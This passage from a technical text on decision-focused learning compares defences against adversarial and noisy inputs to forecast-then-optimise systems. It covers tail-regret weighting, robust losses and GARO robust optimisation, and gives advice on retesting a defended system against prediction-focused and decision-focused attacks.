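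These large improvements are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker because the corruption was random. In Heinrich and colleagues' Germany model, random noise left the error unchanged, but an attack of the same size multiplied it by nine. The test also included no clean inputs, so it doesn't show how much the caution worsens results in normal use.

The published setup has two further problems. First, the formula for the true costs uses the average features instead of each sample's own. If the experiment followed that formula, the features contained no information about the costs, and a model that ignored them would have been accurate and immune to corruption. Second, the formula for test regret uses the ordinary optimiser without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from cautious decisions or from different training.

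### Training on the worst regret

An operator may worry less about average regret than about a few very bad days. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, train the model to reduce the average regret of the worst 10% of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Their method multiplies the gradient of each training example by a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\ell_i/\eta - 1)}},$$

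where $\ell_i$ is the example's SPO+ loss, $\eta$ is the loss that only the worst 10% of the current batch exceed, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight rises. With $\kappa = 10$, an example with twice the threshold loss gets almost full weight, one at the threshold gets half, and one with half the threshold loss gets less than 1%. The optimiser stays the same, and training takes about as long as with SPO+.

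The method was tested on data in which some costs were unpredictable. In the long-tailed shortest-path data, for example, certain roads cost a tenth of their usual amount 80% of the time and three times as much otherwise. The table gives the average regret in the worst 10% of cases.

| Problem | Two-stage | SPO+ | Weighted SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
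| Knapsack, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Shortest path, long-tailed data | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, long-tailed data | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

The weights more than halved the worst regret compared with SPO+ on the long-tailed data, but made almost no difference on the standard data. The two-stage model also did far better than SPO+ on the long-tailed data, and on the shortest-path problem the difference between its result and the weighted model's was within the variation between runs. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting a weakness of SPO+.

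Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith suggest a reason for that weakness in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*. Training on regret favours whichever option turned out best in hindsight, which is often one with highly variable costs. Their robust losses reduce this effect, for example by averaging the costs of similar training examples. Like the weights, these losses protect against noise in the outcomes but not against an attacker.

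Neither method changes the inputs during training, so the model may stay just as easy to attack. In the two-route system, SPO+ has no gradient on the clean input, so that example has no effect on training whatever its weight, even though an attacker could easily change the decision for it. A tester could instead weight the losses computed on attacked inputs, so that training concentrates on the inputs where an attacker can do the most damage. Mandi and colleagues did not try this.

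Avoiding the worst regrets can require a different decision from avoiding the worst costs. Suppose route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth. An operator who wants to avoid long journeys should choose A. But A has a regret of 25 minutes on the tenth day, while B's regret never exceeds 10 minutes. Training on the worst regret would therefore favour B, which is the wrong choice for an ambulance service that must arrive within half an hour.

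### Guarantees when the forecast may be badly wrong

Robust optimisation, the standard way to plan for an uncertain forecast, chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost over all true costs within some distance $\gamma_0$ of the forecast. If the forecast error is no larger than $\gamma_0$, the operator pays at most

$$v^\star(\gamma_0) = \min_{x \in F}\ \max_{\|c - \hat{c}\| \le \gamma_0} c^\top x.$$

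If the error exceeds $\gamma_0$, this guarantee gives no limit on the cost. A very large $\gamma_0$ avoids that problem, but the limit can then be too high to be useful. In the two-route system, allowing for errors up to 17 gives a limit of about 23.2, although the worse route's true cost is only 12.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026) argue in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that modern machine learning makes this choice especially hard, because its forecasts are usually accurate but the provable limits on their error are often enormous. An operator who may be under attack is in a similar position, since the error is small on most days but could be very large on others.

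A knapsack experiment varied $\gamma_0$ and measured how the resulting decisions performed on new data. The values that gave a good balance of average and worst-case cost were so small that no test case fell within the distance $\gamma_0$ of the forecast, so the guarantee applied to none of them.

Minimising the worst-case regret over the same set can lead to a higher worst-case cost than simply trusting the forecast. Kurtz and van Parys give an example of choosing a site for a delivery hub, where this happened for every size of forecast error. Regret also counts missed opportunities, so minimising it can make the decision prepare for unusually favourable outcomes instead of harmful ones.

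Their alternative, called GARO, compares the chosen action with the best action for each possible size of error. The adversarial regret of an action is

$$A(x, \gamma) = \max_{\|c - \hat{c}\| \le \gamma} c^\top x - v^\star(\gamma),$$

the extra worst-case cost compared with an operator who had known in advance that the error could reach $\gamma$. GARO then finds the action that keeps this extra cost low for all sizes of error at once:

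$$\min_{x \in F,\ \alpha \ge 0} \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x,\gamma) \le \alpha\,\phi(\gamma) \ \text{ for every } \gamma \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \gamma_{\max}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets how much extra cost the operator accepts as the error grows. With $\phi = 1$ the allowance is the same for every error size, and with $\phi = v^\star$ it is a fixed percentage of the best achievable worst-case cost. For a linear objective, either choice reduces the problem to two constraints, one for an error of zero and one for $\gamma_{\max}$. Other cases may require solving a separate robust problem for each error size on a grid.

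In the two-route system with split traffic, with $\phi = 1$ and $\gamma_{\max} = 17$, GARO sends 30% of the traffic over B on the clean input. Its regret is 0.59, compared with 0.92 for the penalty that covers the same errors. The cost limit is 10.8 if the forecast is exact and rises to 23.8 if the error reaches 17. Under the decision-focused attack, GARO's regret is 1.18, slightly higher than with the penalty but still well below 2.

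A large $\alpha$ indicates that no single action does well at every error size. On the knapsack problem, most versions of GARO gave a better balance of average and worst-case cost than the other methods, but the forecast there was an average of past data, with no input to attack. Like the norm penalty, GARO has the weakness of guarding against harmless errors as well as harmful ones of the same size. Its practical advantage is that it works with any forecasting model, including one the operator cannot retrain.

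### Choosing a defence and testing it again

The operator should first identify which inputs the attacker can alter. If only the weather feed comes from outside, for example, the operator should alter only weather data during training. Defending the other inputs would reduce accuracy without stopping a realistic attack. The operator can then use the attacker's aim to choose which defence to try first.

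| Attacker's access and aim | Defence to try first | Additional attack for the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Alters inputs to spoil a forecast that several programs use | Adversarial training on forecast error | Decision-focused attack on each program |
| Alters inputs to make one known decision costly | Adversarial training on decision cost | Prediction-focused attack, and changes to the optimiser's other data |
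| Alters the forecast itself, or targets a model the operator cannot retrain | GARO or a norm penalty | Errors larger than the allowance |
| Changes outcomes after the decision | Robust decision-focused training | Both input attacks |
| Alters training data | Reweighting or retraining with records known to be clean | Both input attacks on the retrained model |

Tail-regret training suits operators mainly concerned with rare but natural bad cases, though they should still test the trained system with both input attacks. Of the defences in this section, only the two kinds of adversarial training have been tested against an input attack designed to raise the cost of the decision, both in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Support for using the others against such an attack is mostly theoretical.

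The tester should retest with both the prediction-focused and the decision-focused attack, and has to recompute each one on the defended system. Alterations that worked on the old model may fail on the new one even if the new one is just as vulnerable to different alterations. If the defence changed the optimiser, the decision-focused attack has to take its search direction from the changed optimiser.

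The additional attack matters because a defence can make a system worse in ways its own training doesn't measure. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training on squared error with a budget of 0.03 cut the cost of an input attack of the same size by more than a third. When the power lines' properties changed by up to 15% instead, the same model's cost was 3,882, compared with 3,468 for the undefended model.
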